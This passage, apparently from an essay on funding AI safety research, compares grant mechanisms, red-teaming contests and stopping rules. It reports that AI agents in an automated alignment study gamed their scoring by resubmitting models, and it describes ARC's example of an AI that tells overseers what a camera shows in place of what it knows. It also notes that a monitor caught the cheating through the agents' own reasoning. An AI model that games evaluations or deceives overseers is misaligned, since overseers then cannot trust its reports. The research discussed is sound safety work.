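SFF does the reverse, dividing one person's money among many judges, whom it calls recommenders. Its method is the S-process, short for "simulation process". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), each recommender estimates how much good every additional dollar would do for each applicant. Tallinn, the funder, similarly estimates how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to give a small sum to whichever applicant they think would use it best. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

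An applicant therefore needs only one enthusiastic judge. Suppose five recommenders control $1 million each. Four think a $500,000 project is worthless, and the fifth thinks it is the best in the round. A majority vote would give it nothing. Averaging the amounts each recommender would like to give, as Open Philanthropy's committee did for MIRI, would give it $100,000. Under the S-process, the fifth recommender can fund the whole project.

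In SFF's 2025 round, six recommenders served on a main panel, three on a fairness panel and three on a freedom panel. SFF also created an artificial recommender that averaged everyone else's opinions. The recommendations totaled $34.3 million. They included $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $1,561,000 came from the freedom panel and only $46,000 from the main panel. The artificial recommender accounted for none of MIRI's money but $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, which suggests that many judges liked FAR.AI moderately.

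These figures overstate the disagreement about MIRI. Once one judge has funded an applicant, another dollar does less good there, so other judges who like the applicant may fund others instead. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, also sat on the main panel, and SFF's rules have prevented recommenders from funding organisations in which they have a conflict of interest.

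An enthusiastic minority can keep a project going until others support it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, received $505,000 in the 2024 round, about 70 percent of it from the freedom panel, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). In 2025 it was to receive about $2 million, three-quarters of it from the main panel. The early grant may not have been decisive, because the group had become much better known by then and the recommenders may have changed.

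The S-process has also helped keep agent foundations going on a modest scale. In 2025 SFF recommended about $1.2 million in total for the Agent Foundations Field Network, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, the Eisenstat Research Program and the researcher John Wentworth, all of whom work in or near that tradition. That was less than 4 percent of the round, and both the main and freedom panels contributed. Under Kitcher's argument, a premise that most people in a field doubt but that may still be true should get roughly this kind of modest support.

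However, Tallinn can give the judges very unequal influence. SFF had expected the freedom and fairness panels to direct $2 million to $4 million each. The freedom panel directed $14 million, almost as much as the main panel, which had twice as many members, while the fairness panel directed $1.8 million. A funder who invites a wide range of judges may still give most of the money to those he already agrees with, and he may be right to do so if their recommendations are better.

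The S-process also demands a lot of its recommenders. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by a participant, says that many recommenders lacked experience or information, and that some misunderstood the estimates they were entering. In several cases the figures apparently did not represent the recommender's views until the participant intervened. Independent judgement is of little use if the software acts on figures that don't reflect it.

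The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds from late 2019 to 2025 totaled about $146 million, according to its announcements, including the list in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Most of the recent money went to AI, but some went to causes such as biosecurity and longevity.

### Regranting and Lightcone Commons

Regranting means giving several individuals budgets from which each makes grants independently, without needing a committee to agree. Manifund runs the best-known scheme of this kind in AI safety. Its grants are small. Manifund's figures for 2025 imply an average of about $26,000 across its own 234 grants, compared with about $1.8 million across 226 from Coefficient Giving and $390,000 across 89 from SFF. The largest grants that Manifund lists for individual regrantors include $200,000 for the research group Forethought and $85,000 for a feature film about humanity gradually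 losing power to AI.

A small grant can pay for a first experiment or a few months of somebody's time, but it can't support a team for years. If an agenda needs a critical mass of researchers, regranting may start it, but a larger funder will have to take over.

SFF also lets individuals, whom it calls speculators, make quick grants between rounds. It reports about 40 speculators, with a combined budget of around $20 million. Their budgets can grow if a later round endorses their choices, which rewards them for spotting good projects early but also for guessing what the recommenders will like. Applicants need a speculator's support to be sure that the recommenders will consider them, so a project based on a premise that only a recommender would have liked could be screened out before the recommenders see it.

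Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process, has since opened a version of it to more funders. On the new platform, described in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), evaluators rank the projects they would fund and say how much each should get before the money moves to the next. A funder can rank projects directly, rank evaluators whose lists she trusts, or do both. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $6 million and another has $2 million, and both would give a project $100,000. The first pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. If the second would fund the project up to $150,000, she pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

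The first round was to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz had offered about $5 million. Habryka planned to announce recommendations by 23 October 2026 and then hold a round every three months.

Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money funders send through them, so one who directs $5 million earns $100,000. The fee may attract capable people who would not do the work unpaid, but it also gives them a reason to recommend what funders already like. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), himself an evaluator on the platform, accepts in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that evaluators could game the system to some extent but thinks others would notice. Conforming to a funder's taste would be harder to notice than gaming the rankings, because an evaluator could do it sincerely.

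### Staged funding

A funder can back an unlikely premise more cheaply by paying in stages. Suppose a £20 million project has a 10 percent chance of producing something worth £100 million. Its expected return is £10 million, half its cost, so the funder should decline. But if the first £1 million would reliably show whether the premise was true, the funder could stop there nine times out of ten. The expected cost would fall to £2.9 million, and the project would be well worth starting.

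The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, designed part of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in this way. The programme's premise is that AI systems can produce work with mathematical guarantees of its safety, and that a separate system can check those guarantees against a model of the world. For the machine learning part, ARIA planned to pay several teams for a few months to write full proposals and then give £18 million to one organisation. The first stage could test the teams and their plans, but it was too short to show whether such guarantees would work for powerful AI. It therefore offered much less protection against a false premise than the reliable test in the example.

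### Looking for unfashionable premises

Even a funder who wants variety may receive only familiar proposals. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London, tried to produce unfamiliar ones. Its incubator, Refine, paid a small group for three months to develop their own approaches to alignment instead of joining a mentor's agenda. Adam Shimi, who organised it, wrote that November that Conjecture planned no second group because the programme would have needed more effort to fully achieve its aims, and the company preferred to spend that effort on other projects.

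Refine was a single short trial with few participants, so it is weak evidence about incubators in general. Its participants also had a harder task than fellows who join a mentor's project, because someone starting from a new premise must first work out which problems are worth solving.

AE Studio, a software company in Los Angeles, argued in 2023 that alignment researchers had explored only a small fraction of the plausible approaches, and that the company should therefore pursue several unusual ones. Its consulting income allowed it to start without a safety funder's agreement.

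One of its ideas came from research on empathy. The researchers trained language models to represent themselves and others more similarly, expecting this to make them less likely to deceive. In a simple scenario about misdirecting a burglar, the training cut deceptive answers from 74 to 17 percent in one small model, and from 100 to 9 percent in a larger one. This is a promising result for an idea that few others were pursuing, though it does not show that the method would work on a capable model that had reasons to hide its deception. A funder could use such a result to decide whether to pay for a harder test. Refine's participants had little time to produce results of this kind.

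### The risks of having many judges

If any judge can fund a project alone, the most mistaken judge may decide whether it goes ahead. Suppose twelve judges independently consider a project that would do harm, perhaps by publishing a method that makes dangerous AI easier to build. If each has a 5 percent chance of thinking it is beneficial, the chance that at least one will want to fund it is 46 percent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse.

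One remedy is to ask each judge to defer to what the others would decide, but that would also eliminate the unusual grants that funders invited several judges to find. A veto limited to harmful projects would preserve more diversity than a veto on projects that merely seem unpromising. Tallinn can use his final say in SFF's rounds as this kind of limited veto. Habryka deliberately designed Lightcone Commons so that no funder or evaluator can block another's grant, although his organisation may refuse to handle the payment.

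Using many judges also takes more time, because several people read and investigate the same applications. Habryka expects each new evaluator to spend at least 40 to 50 hours preparing and another 20 to 30 hours on each round. Seven evaluators had agreed to join the first round, which implies at least 280 hours of preparation. That is little time for distributing $20 million, but it would be hard to justify for a $200,000 fund. A shared system helps applicants by letting them submit one application to several funders. Lightcone Commons also imports applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and a newer site, grantmaking.ai.

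But sharing applications can make judges less independent. Lightcone Commons staff give each application ratings of one to five stars before the evaluators read it, and evaluators can see each other's rankings by default. They can correct one another's errors and fill gaps in each other's portfolios, but they resemble the doctors who see every result. Funders seldom learn quickly whether a grant has improved safety, so an early mistaken opinion may spread among evaluators before any evidence contradicts it.

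Many of the judges also come from the same circles. Mowshowitz and Soares were SFF recommenders in 2025 and then agreed to be evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another evaluator, is from MIRI, like Soares. Caleb Parikh, also an evaluator, manages two funds that planned to contribute about $2 million each. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) announced a $1 million round whose judges included the chief executive of MATS, the mentoring programme.

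Adding a new judge doesn't always add a new source of money. FAR.AI makes grants to researchers nominated by experts with strong track records. The money comes from a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page. FAR.AI can make different choices from Open Philanthropy's staff, but both would lose their funding if the same donor withdrew.

A little statistics shows how much overlap matters. If n judges make errors with the same spread, and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, the average of their opinions is as accurate as the average of

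n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI safety's grantmakers. In SFF's second round of 2021, though, most of the $9.6 million went to organisations that used effective altruism's name or branding in their applications, even though SFF had no formal connection with the movement. Adding a judge from another discipline may therefore do more for a portfolio than adding five from the same network.

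### Lotteries and evidence about results

The published record of these schemes is mainly a list of the grants they made. It shows that different judges support different projects, but not that their choices led to better research than a single good judge's would have. A later success, such as the growth of the AI Futures Project, does not show this either, because people are more likely to notice the unusual grants that worked out than the ones that failed.

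Some funders in other sciences award grants partly by lottery. Since 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support potentially transformative ideas. Reviewers first remove proposals that are not viable or not transformative, and the council then draws the winners from the rest. The Volkswagen Foundation introduced a partial lottery for risky projects in 2017, and the British Academy began a trial for small grants in 2022. An unfashionable proposal that passes the initial check has the same chance as a popular one, but reviewers can still reject it during that check because they dislike its premise.

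In a survey of applicants to the New Zealand council, 63 percent accepted random selection for Explorer Grants, but only 40 percent accepted it for other kinds of grant. A funder needs willing applicants to run a lottery, but their acceptance does not show whether the winners did more valuable work than the applicants reviewers would have chosen.

A lottery can also help measure what grants achieve. If chance decides which borderline applicants receive money, the funded and unfunded groups should otherwise be similar, and a funder can compare them a few years later. If 45 percent of funded applicants and 30 percent of unfunded ones would produce a useful result, a study would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The Alignment Project's whole shortlist had 101 proposals, and most were presumably not borderline. Funders could combine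 their borderline applicants, which a shared application system would make easier, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a useful result.

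## Red-teaming agendas and fixing tests in advance

Independent judges and lotteries can get money to a neglected premise, but they don't show when a funded premise has failed. One way to find out is to red-team the agenda, which means organising criticism to find the reasons it would fail. Another is to set a stopping rule, a result or date fixed in advance at which researchers or funders will cut the agenda back or drop it.

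Critics are most likely to end lock-in if they name the design premise, specify what would count against it, and reach someone who can move money or staff. An essay complaining that interpretability is overhyped does none of these. In early 2024, a more useful critic of SAEs might have argued that they deserved a large team only if they revealed things that simpler methods missed, and proposed four tasks on which to compare them with linear probes. If a research director had then agreed to reassign half the team if SAEs lost to the probes on three of the four, everyone would have known in advance which results would shrink the team. Karnofsky's 2012 critique of MIRI named a premise, and the 2016 review reached the funder that had commissioned it, but neither specified a result that would end funding.

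### Contests about risk and timelines

In 2022 the Effective Altruism Criticism and Red Teaming Contest drew 341 entries, and its judges divided $120,000 among 31 of them. The top prizes went to two posts on how the charity evaluator GiveWell models cost-effectiveness, an essay on population ethics, and Jennifer Lin's review of a well-known forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. None of the public winners examined a technical AI safety agenda.

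The clearest known consequence came from an entry that won only $1,000. Its three authors recalculated GiveWell's estimate of the value of deworming children and argued that GiveWell had not allowed for the benefits fading over time. GiveWell agreed that it should take more account of this, and said that doing so earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. The critique could have this effect because GiveWell had published a model linking its assumptions to its grants. AI safety agendas seldom have a comparable model for critics to correct.

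Another entry warned that effective altruism's reliance on Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, gave the movement reasons not to examine him closely. The entry won nothing, though one judge later listed it among those worth reading. FTX went bankrupt ten weeks after the contest closed. The entry had described the dependence on one donor that made the bankruptcy so damaging, though it had not predicted the bankruptcy itself.

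A judge who read 170 entries found that most made the same points, some dating from 2011. He thought this could mean either that the movement ignored its critics or that the critics had not read each other. He also thought fundamental criticism takes about three years to change someone's mind, by which time the person has forgotten where it came from. If he is right, asking judges straight afterwards what they learned will understate a contest's effect, though an organiser could also use this argument to excuse a contest that achieved nothing.

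The Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking arm, specified much more exactly what it wanted to learn. In September 2022, Nick Beckstead published his probabilities for three claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any job as cheaply as a person. He offered prizes for published analysis that shifted those probabilities far enough.

| Claim | Starting probability | $500,000 prize | $1.5 million prize |
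|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, losing control of it will cause an existential catastrophe | 15% | Down to 7% or up to 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| People will develop AGI by 2043 | 20% | Down to 10% or up to 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| People will develop AGI by 2100 | 60% | Down to 30% | None |

Lowering the first probability from 15 to 7 percent requires, by Bayes' rule, evidence that is about 2.3 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Lowering it below 3 percent requires evidence at least 5.7 times as likely. Neither demand is extreme. Beckstead wrote that better answers could change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

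He also recognised that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions on AI risk would admit to a mistake. So the fund planned to have a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, review some entries. The panel could recommend an award of at least $200,000 if it thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes. This resembles Dunegan's remedy for escalation, in which different people make the initial and later decisions. But FTX collapsed before the contest's deadline, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

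In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a successor contest with $225,000 in prizes. Entrants had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of a catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Panelists' estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 percent for the first and from about 5 to 50 percent for the second. Judges based two-thirds of their decision on whether an essay changed their beliefs about these questions and one-third on whether it clarified the concepts. The rules did not require an essay to shift any probability by a set amount to win.

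Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges chose six winners from 135 submissions. Most of the winning essays argued that AI was less dangerous or further away than Open Philanthropy thought. When a reader asked how much Open Philanthropy's views had changed, Schukraft replied that he would not describe the winners as "collectively moving our views a ton". Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a panelist's mind, and how. Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that most of the effort would be wasted, because nobody outside the panel knew which arguments the judges had accepted.

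A small change in the judges' views does not prove they were stubborn. If their starting beliefs were reasonable, good criticism might not have moved them far, and several readers thought that one of the two first-prize essays had already been convincingly rebutted. But the judges could have anonymously published their probabilities from before and after reading the finalists. Outsiders would then have known whether one sceptic had changed his mind or everyone had moved slightly.

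Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters had debated existential risks. Schukraft called its results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. The tournament had finished months before the contest opened, so the contest had not prompted the criticism that Open Philanthropy valued most.

Both AI contests tested beliefs about risk and timelines, not research agendas. A grantmaker who lowers her estimate of the risk from 15 to 7 percent might spend less on AI safety without changing how she divides the money between interpretability and agent foundations. Timelines do affect that choice, because slow theoretical work is less attractive if powerful AI is close. MIRI gave this as one of its reasons for ending its closed programme. But funders can't use AGI timelines to determine whether networks store concepts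 as sparse features.

### Prizes for proposals and counterexamples

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, ran a contest on the problem it was then working on, which it called eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to train an AI to answer questions honestly when the AI knows the answer and people may not.

ARC illustrated the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that people watching still see a diamond. The AI may know what happened. An obvious way to make it report the theft is to reward it for correct answers in many cases that people can check. But it would earn the same rewards if it learned to say whatever a person watching the camera would believe, and it would then say that the diamond was still in the vault.

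The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) was unsolved in the worst case. For every strategy ARC had thought of, it could describe a model that would give clearly bad answers even though it had the information to answer correctly. Such a model is a counterexample to the training method, and finding one requires only a careful argument. A proposal had to survive this kind of attack, so entrants knew in advance what would count against it.

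The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round brought 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom received a total of $70,000. By the end of the contest, there were 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, which was more overlap than it had expected. Perhaps ARC had already found most of the promising ideas, or perhaps the entrants thought alike because they had all learned about the problem from ARC's report.

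The contest also found talent. Sam Marks, who won the largest first-round award, later worked on SAEs at Anthropic, and another winner, Jacob Hilton, joined ARC. But the entrants came from a fairly small network. Karnofsky, for example, would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board.

A counterexample can quickly eliminate a method, but it does not test the agenda's premise. ARC's premise was that researchers should look for a method that works even in the worst case. ARC acknowledged that the bad cases might never arise in practice, so a method that failed its test might still have worked on every real system. Someone who thought ARC was demanding too much could not challenge that standard by entering, because the rules required every method to meet it.

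### Critiques of labs and agendas

In 2023 anonymous critics using the name Omega published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on the Effective Altruism Forum. They criticised Redwood Research for having few senior machine learning researchers, engaging too little with other academics, and producing less than they expected for its funding, most of which came from Open Philanthropy. They were harsher about Conjecture, the London start-up that had run Refine, and advised people not to work there. Redwood's leaders accepted some of the criticism and disputed some of it. Conjecture offered to debate in public.

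Omega's anonymity is understandable in a field where one funder supports so many employers, but it prevented readers from checking whether the critics worked for a rival. Their complaints were mostly about how the labs were run, which doesn't settle whether the premises of the labs' research were true. Redwood later moved much of its effort to AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. It had other reasons to change direction, including disappointment with its earlier projects, so the move is poor evidence that the critique worked.

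Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses in France, criticized the interpretability agenda in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He took a list of reasons for doing interpretability, compiled by Neel Nanda, and argued against most of them one at a time. He often objected that some other method could achieve the same goal more easily. For example, he thought that researchers were a long way from detecting deception by looking inside a model, and should put more effort into preventing it. He also worried that interpretability was drawing in too many newcomers.

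Nanda replied at length, so the criticism reached someone who could reassign staff. But Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* two months after Segerie's critique, and the field's interest in SAEs grew rapidly over the following year. Nanda's team changed direction only after its own comparison with linear probes, along with other groups' results, had turned out badly for SAEs. Segerie and Hendrycks had made the general case against interpretability much earlier, but a team leader could not tell from it which experiment to run. The later experiments supported Segerie's point about simpler methods for only some of the uses he had discussed.

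The mathematician John Wentworth criticised almost the whole field in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (2024). He argued that researchers choose problems on which they can make visible progress, like a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. In his view, funders and employers reward them for this while the problems most likely to kill people stay unsolved. He proposed recruiting people with the technical ability of a strong physics postdoc, who could work on the hard problems.

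In Wentworth's explanation, as in Akerlof and Michaillat's model, selection can lead a field astray even if everyone in it is sincere. His explanation is hard to test, because visible progress could mean that researchers have chosen easy problems or that they are solving the right ones. To tell the difference, people would have to agree on which problems are the hard ones that matter, and AI safety is divided into agendas because they disagree about that. Wentworth also works on one of the neglected theoretical agendas, so his remedy would bring colleagues and money to research like his own.

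### Keeping a public record

To show that staff did not move away from an agenda after bad news, critics need to know how many people were working on it. The annual *Shallow review of technical AI safety* is the nearest thing to a public register. For each agenda, it lists the aim, how the work is supposed to help, who works on it and what they have published. The 2023 and 2024 editions also linked to critiques of many of the agendas, so a newcomer could read the case against an agenda alongside the case for it.

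The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) is a typical entry. It summarises the theory of change, which is that researchers can use light interpretability tools and feedback from proxy tasks to build monitoring that works on real models soon. It lists ten names and three recent publications, and estimates that the agenda has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time workers.

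The range is so wide that the estimate could still be correct if half the staff left. The names are also a rough guide, since they include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, neither of whom mainly builds interpretability tools. Still, rough figures gathered in the same way every year could reveal a large shift between agendas. The compilers could make the register more useful by asking each agenda's leaders what result would make them abandon it, then reprinting their answers the next year beside what had happened.

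### Stopping rules and registered tests

Drug companies have long decided in advance what would count as failure. Before a large clinical trial, researchers register the main outcome they will measure. They may also agree to have an independent committee examine the results partway through and recommend stopping the trial if the drug has little chance of succeeding.

Registration makes it harder to switch to a more flattering outcome after a disappointing result. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other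 things changed in those years, including the quality of the ordinary care against which new treatments were tested.

How much people would lose by stopping a project also affects whether they stop. In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein compared 235 cancer drugs from established companies and from young companies that had never brought a drug to market. The young companies were more likely to move a drug from the first phase of testing to the second, but their second-phase results were much worse and fewer of their drugs reached the third. The pattern was stronger among young companies with plenty of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers with only one promising drug were reluctant to give it up, while managers with several could drop a weak one and keep their jobs.

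A research group built around a single premise is like the young company. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was more like the established company, because it could stop improving SAEs and still have other work. This suggests that funders who want honest stopping rules should promise grantees a year or two of support after a failed test. Otherwise, a grantee who would lose her salary if the test failed has a strong reason to propose one that she cannot fail.

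The rule also has to be specific enough to bind the people who made it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep renewing MIRI's grant without a stronger case for the research, but it did not say what would make the case strong enough. A more specific rule would name the test, the date, the person who will judge the result and the size of the cut. The cut can be partial, as in the earlier example based on Kitcher's formula, where unfavourable evidence justified moving only about half of the researchers working on the favourite premise.

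### How a fixed test can kill a sound agenda

A stopping rule works badly when a good agenda takes a long time to produce anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agenda faces one test a year for three years. A sound agenda has an 80 percent chance of passing each test, and an unsound one has a 20 percent chance. A third agenda is sound but slow, with a 20 percent chance of passing in the first year, 50 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third. If the results are independent, the chances of survival are as follows.

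| Condition for continuing after three years | Sound | Sound but slow | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the first test | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Passes all three | 51% | 8% | 1% |
| Passes at least two | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Passes at least one | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| Passes the third test | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The first-year test cannot distinguish the slow agenda from the unsound one, so using it to choose between them would be no better than tossing a coin. Requiring a pass every year eliminates about half of the sound agendas and almost all of the slow ones, even though it looks rigorous. Waiting for the third test is fair to the slow agenda but means funding the unsound one for two more years, which costs little if it employs five people and a lot if it employs two hundred.

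In cancer research, for example, Pfizer stopped a large trial of tremelimumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours, in 2008 after an interim analysis suggested that it would not beat chemotherapy in patients with advanced melanoma. Two years later researchers reported that ipilimumab, which blocks the same molecule, helped such patients live longer, and the US regulator approved it in 2011. These drugs can take months to show a benefit, so an early analysis may miss it. Longer follow-up of Pfizer's trial still found no clear advantage, so the company may have been right to stop it, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the result that the whole approach had failed. Work on the approach continued because Bristol-Myers Squibb was also testing it.

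Stopping rules are therefore safer in a field with several funders, where one funder's mistake does not end an agenda. They also suit interpretability better than agent foundations, where a funder could set a review date but would struggle to say what result should decide the review.

### Cheaper tests from automated research

AI systems can now carry out some of these comparisons themselves. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an AI agent to reduce failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. In another 2026 study, Anthropic reported that its agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

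The largest test so far came in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of agents ten failures to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one processor, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and tried again for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

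For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would have closed half the gap. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 have an average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed by improving two benchmarks and ignoring the third. The researchers also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

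The study used a form of registration. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it. The system locked the text before any results came in, so nobody could rewrite the reasoning to suit the outcome. Other programs checked that the code matched the paper and did not use the benchmarks' own data.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also beat proposals from 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for the human proposals. Those averages overstate the agents' advantage,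 because their best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. The people had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the human results as a direct comparison.

The cost saving matters more for lock-in. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computing needed to train the models, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. At that price, a research director could compare two rival methods before hiring a team for either, and would have little sunk cost if both failed.

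However, the agents did not look for rival approaches by default. For each failure, they mostly settled on the method that dominated the published research. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 percent used a single family of techniques. Starting 30 runs from human ideas did not improve the results, but those agents were free to abandon the idea after giving it a fair try, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well each human idea would have done if an agent had been made to stick with it.

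When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another model rated as sufficiently novel, benchmark scores held steady or improved. In a separate test of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So the standard approach is not always best, and a funder who wants to compare premises would have to give each its own agents and budget.

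Someone also has to check the agents' work. A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The program relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where they tended to admit what they were doing. Anthropic warns that future models may not be so open. If agents working from one premise cheated more successfully than agents working from another, the comparison would favour the wrong premise.

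The method reaches only failures that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to improve against if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that some failures may appear only during days of continuous work, so each trial would take far longer than 30 minutes. Existing tests can also miss serious problems. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe.

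Experiments on current models also cannot settle premises about much more capable systems. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, close to the 72 percent that the released version achieved after Anthropic's full training. But Sonnet 5 scored 156 on a general index of capability and Opus 4.8 scored 158, so the result does not show whether a model could do the same for a far more capable successor. No number of such runs could show whether engineers need a mathematical theory of agents, or whether ARC was right to insist on the worst case.

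Cheap automated tests could make Wentworth's streetlight problem worse if funders come to expect a benchmark score from every agenda. They could also ease it, because each comparison agents can run for $1,000 frees people to work on premises nobody yet knows how to test.
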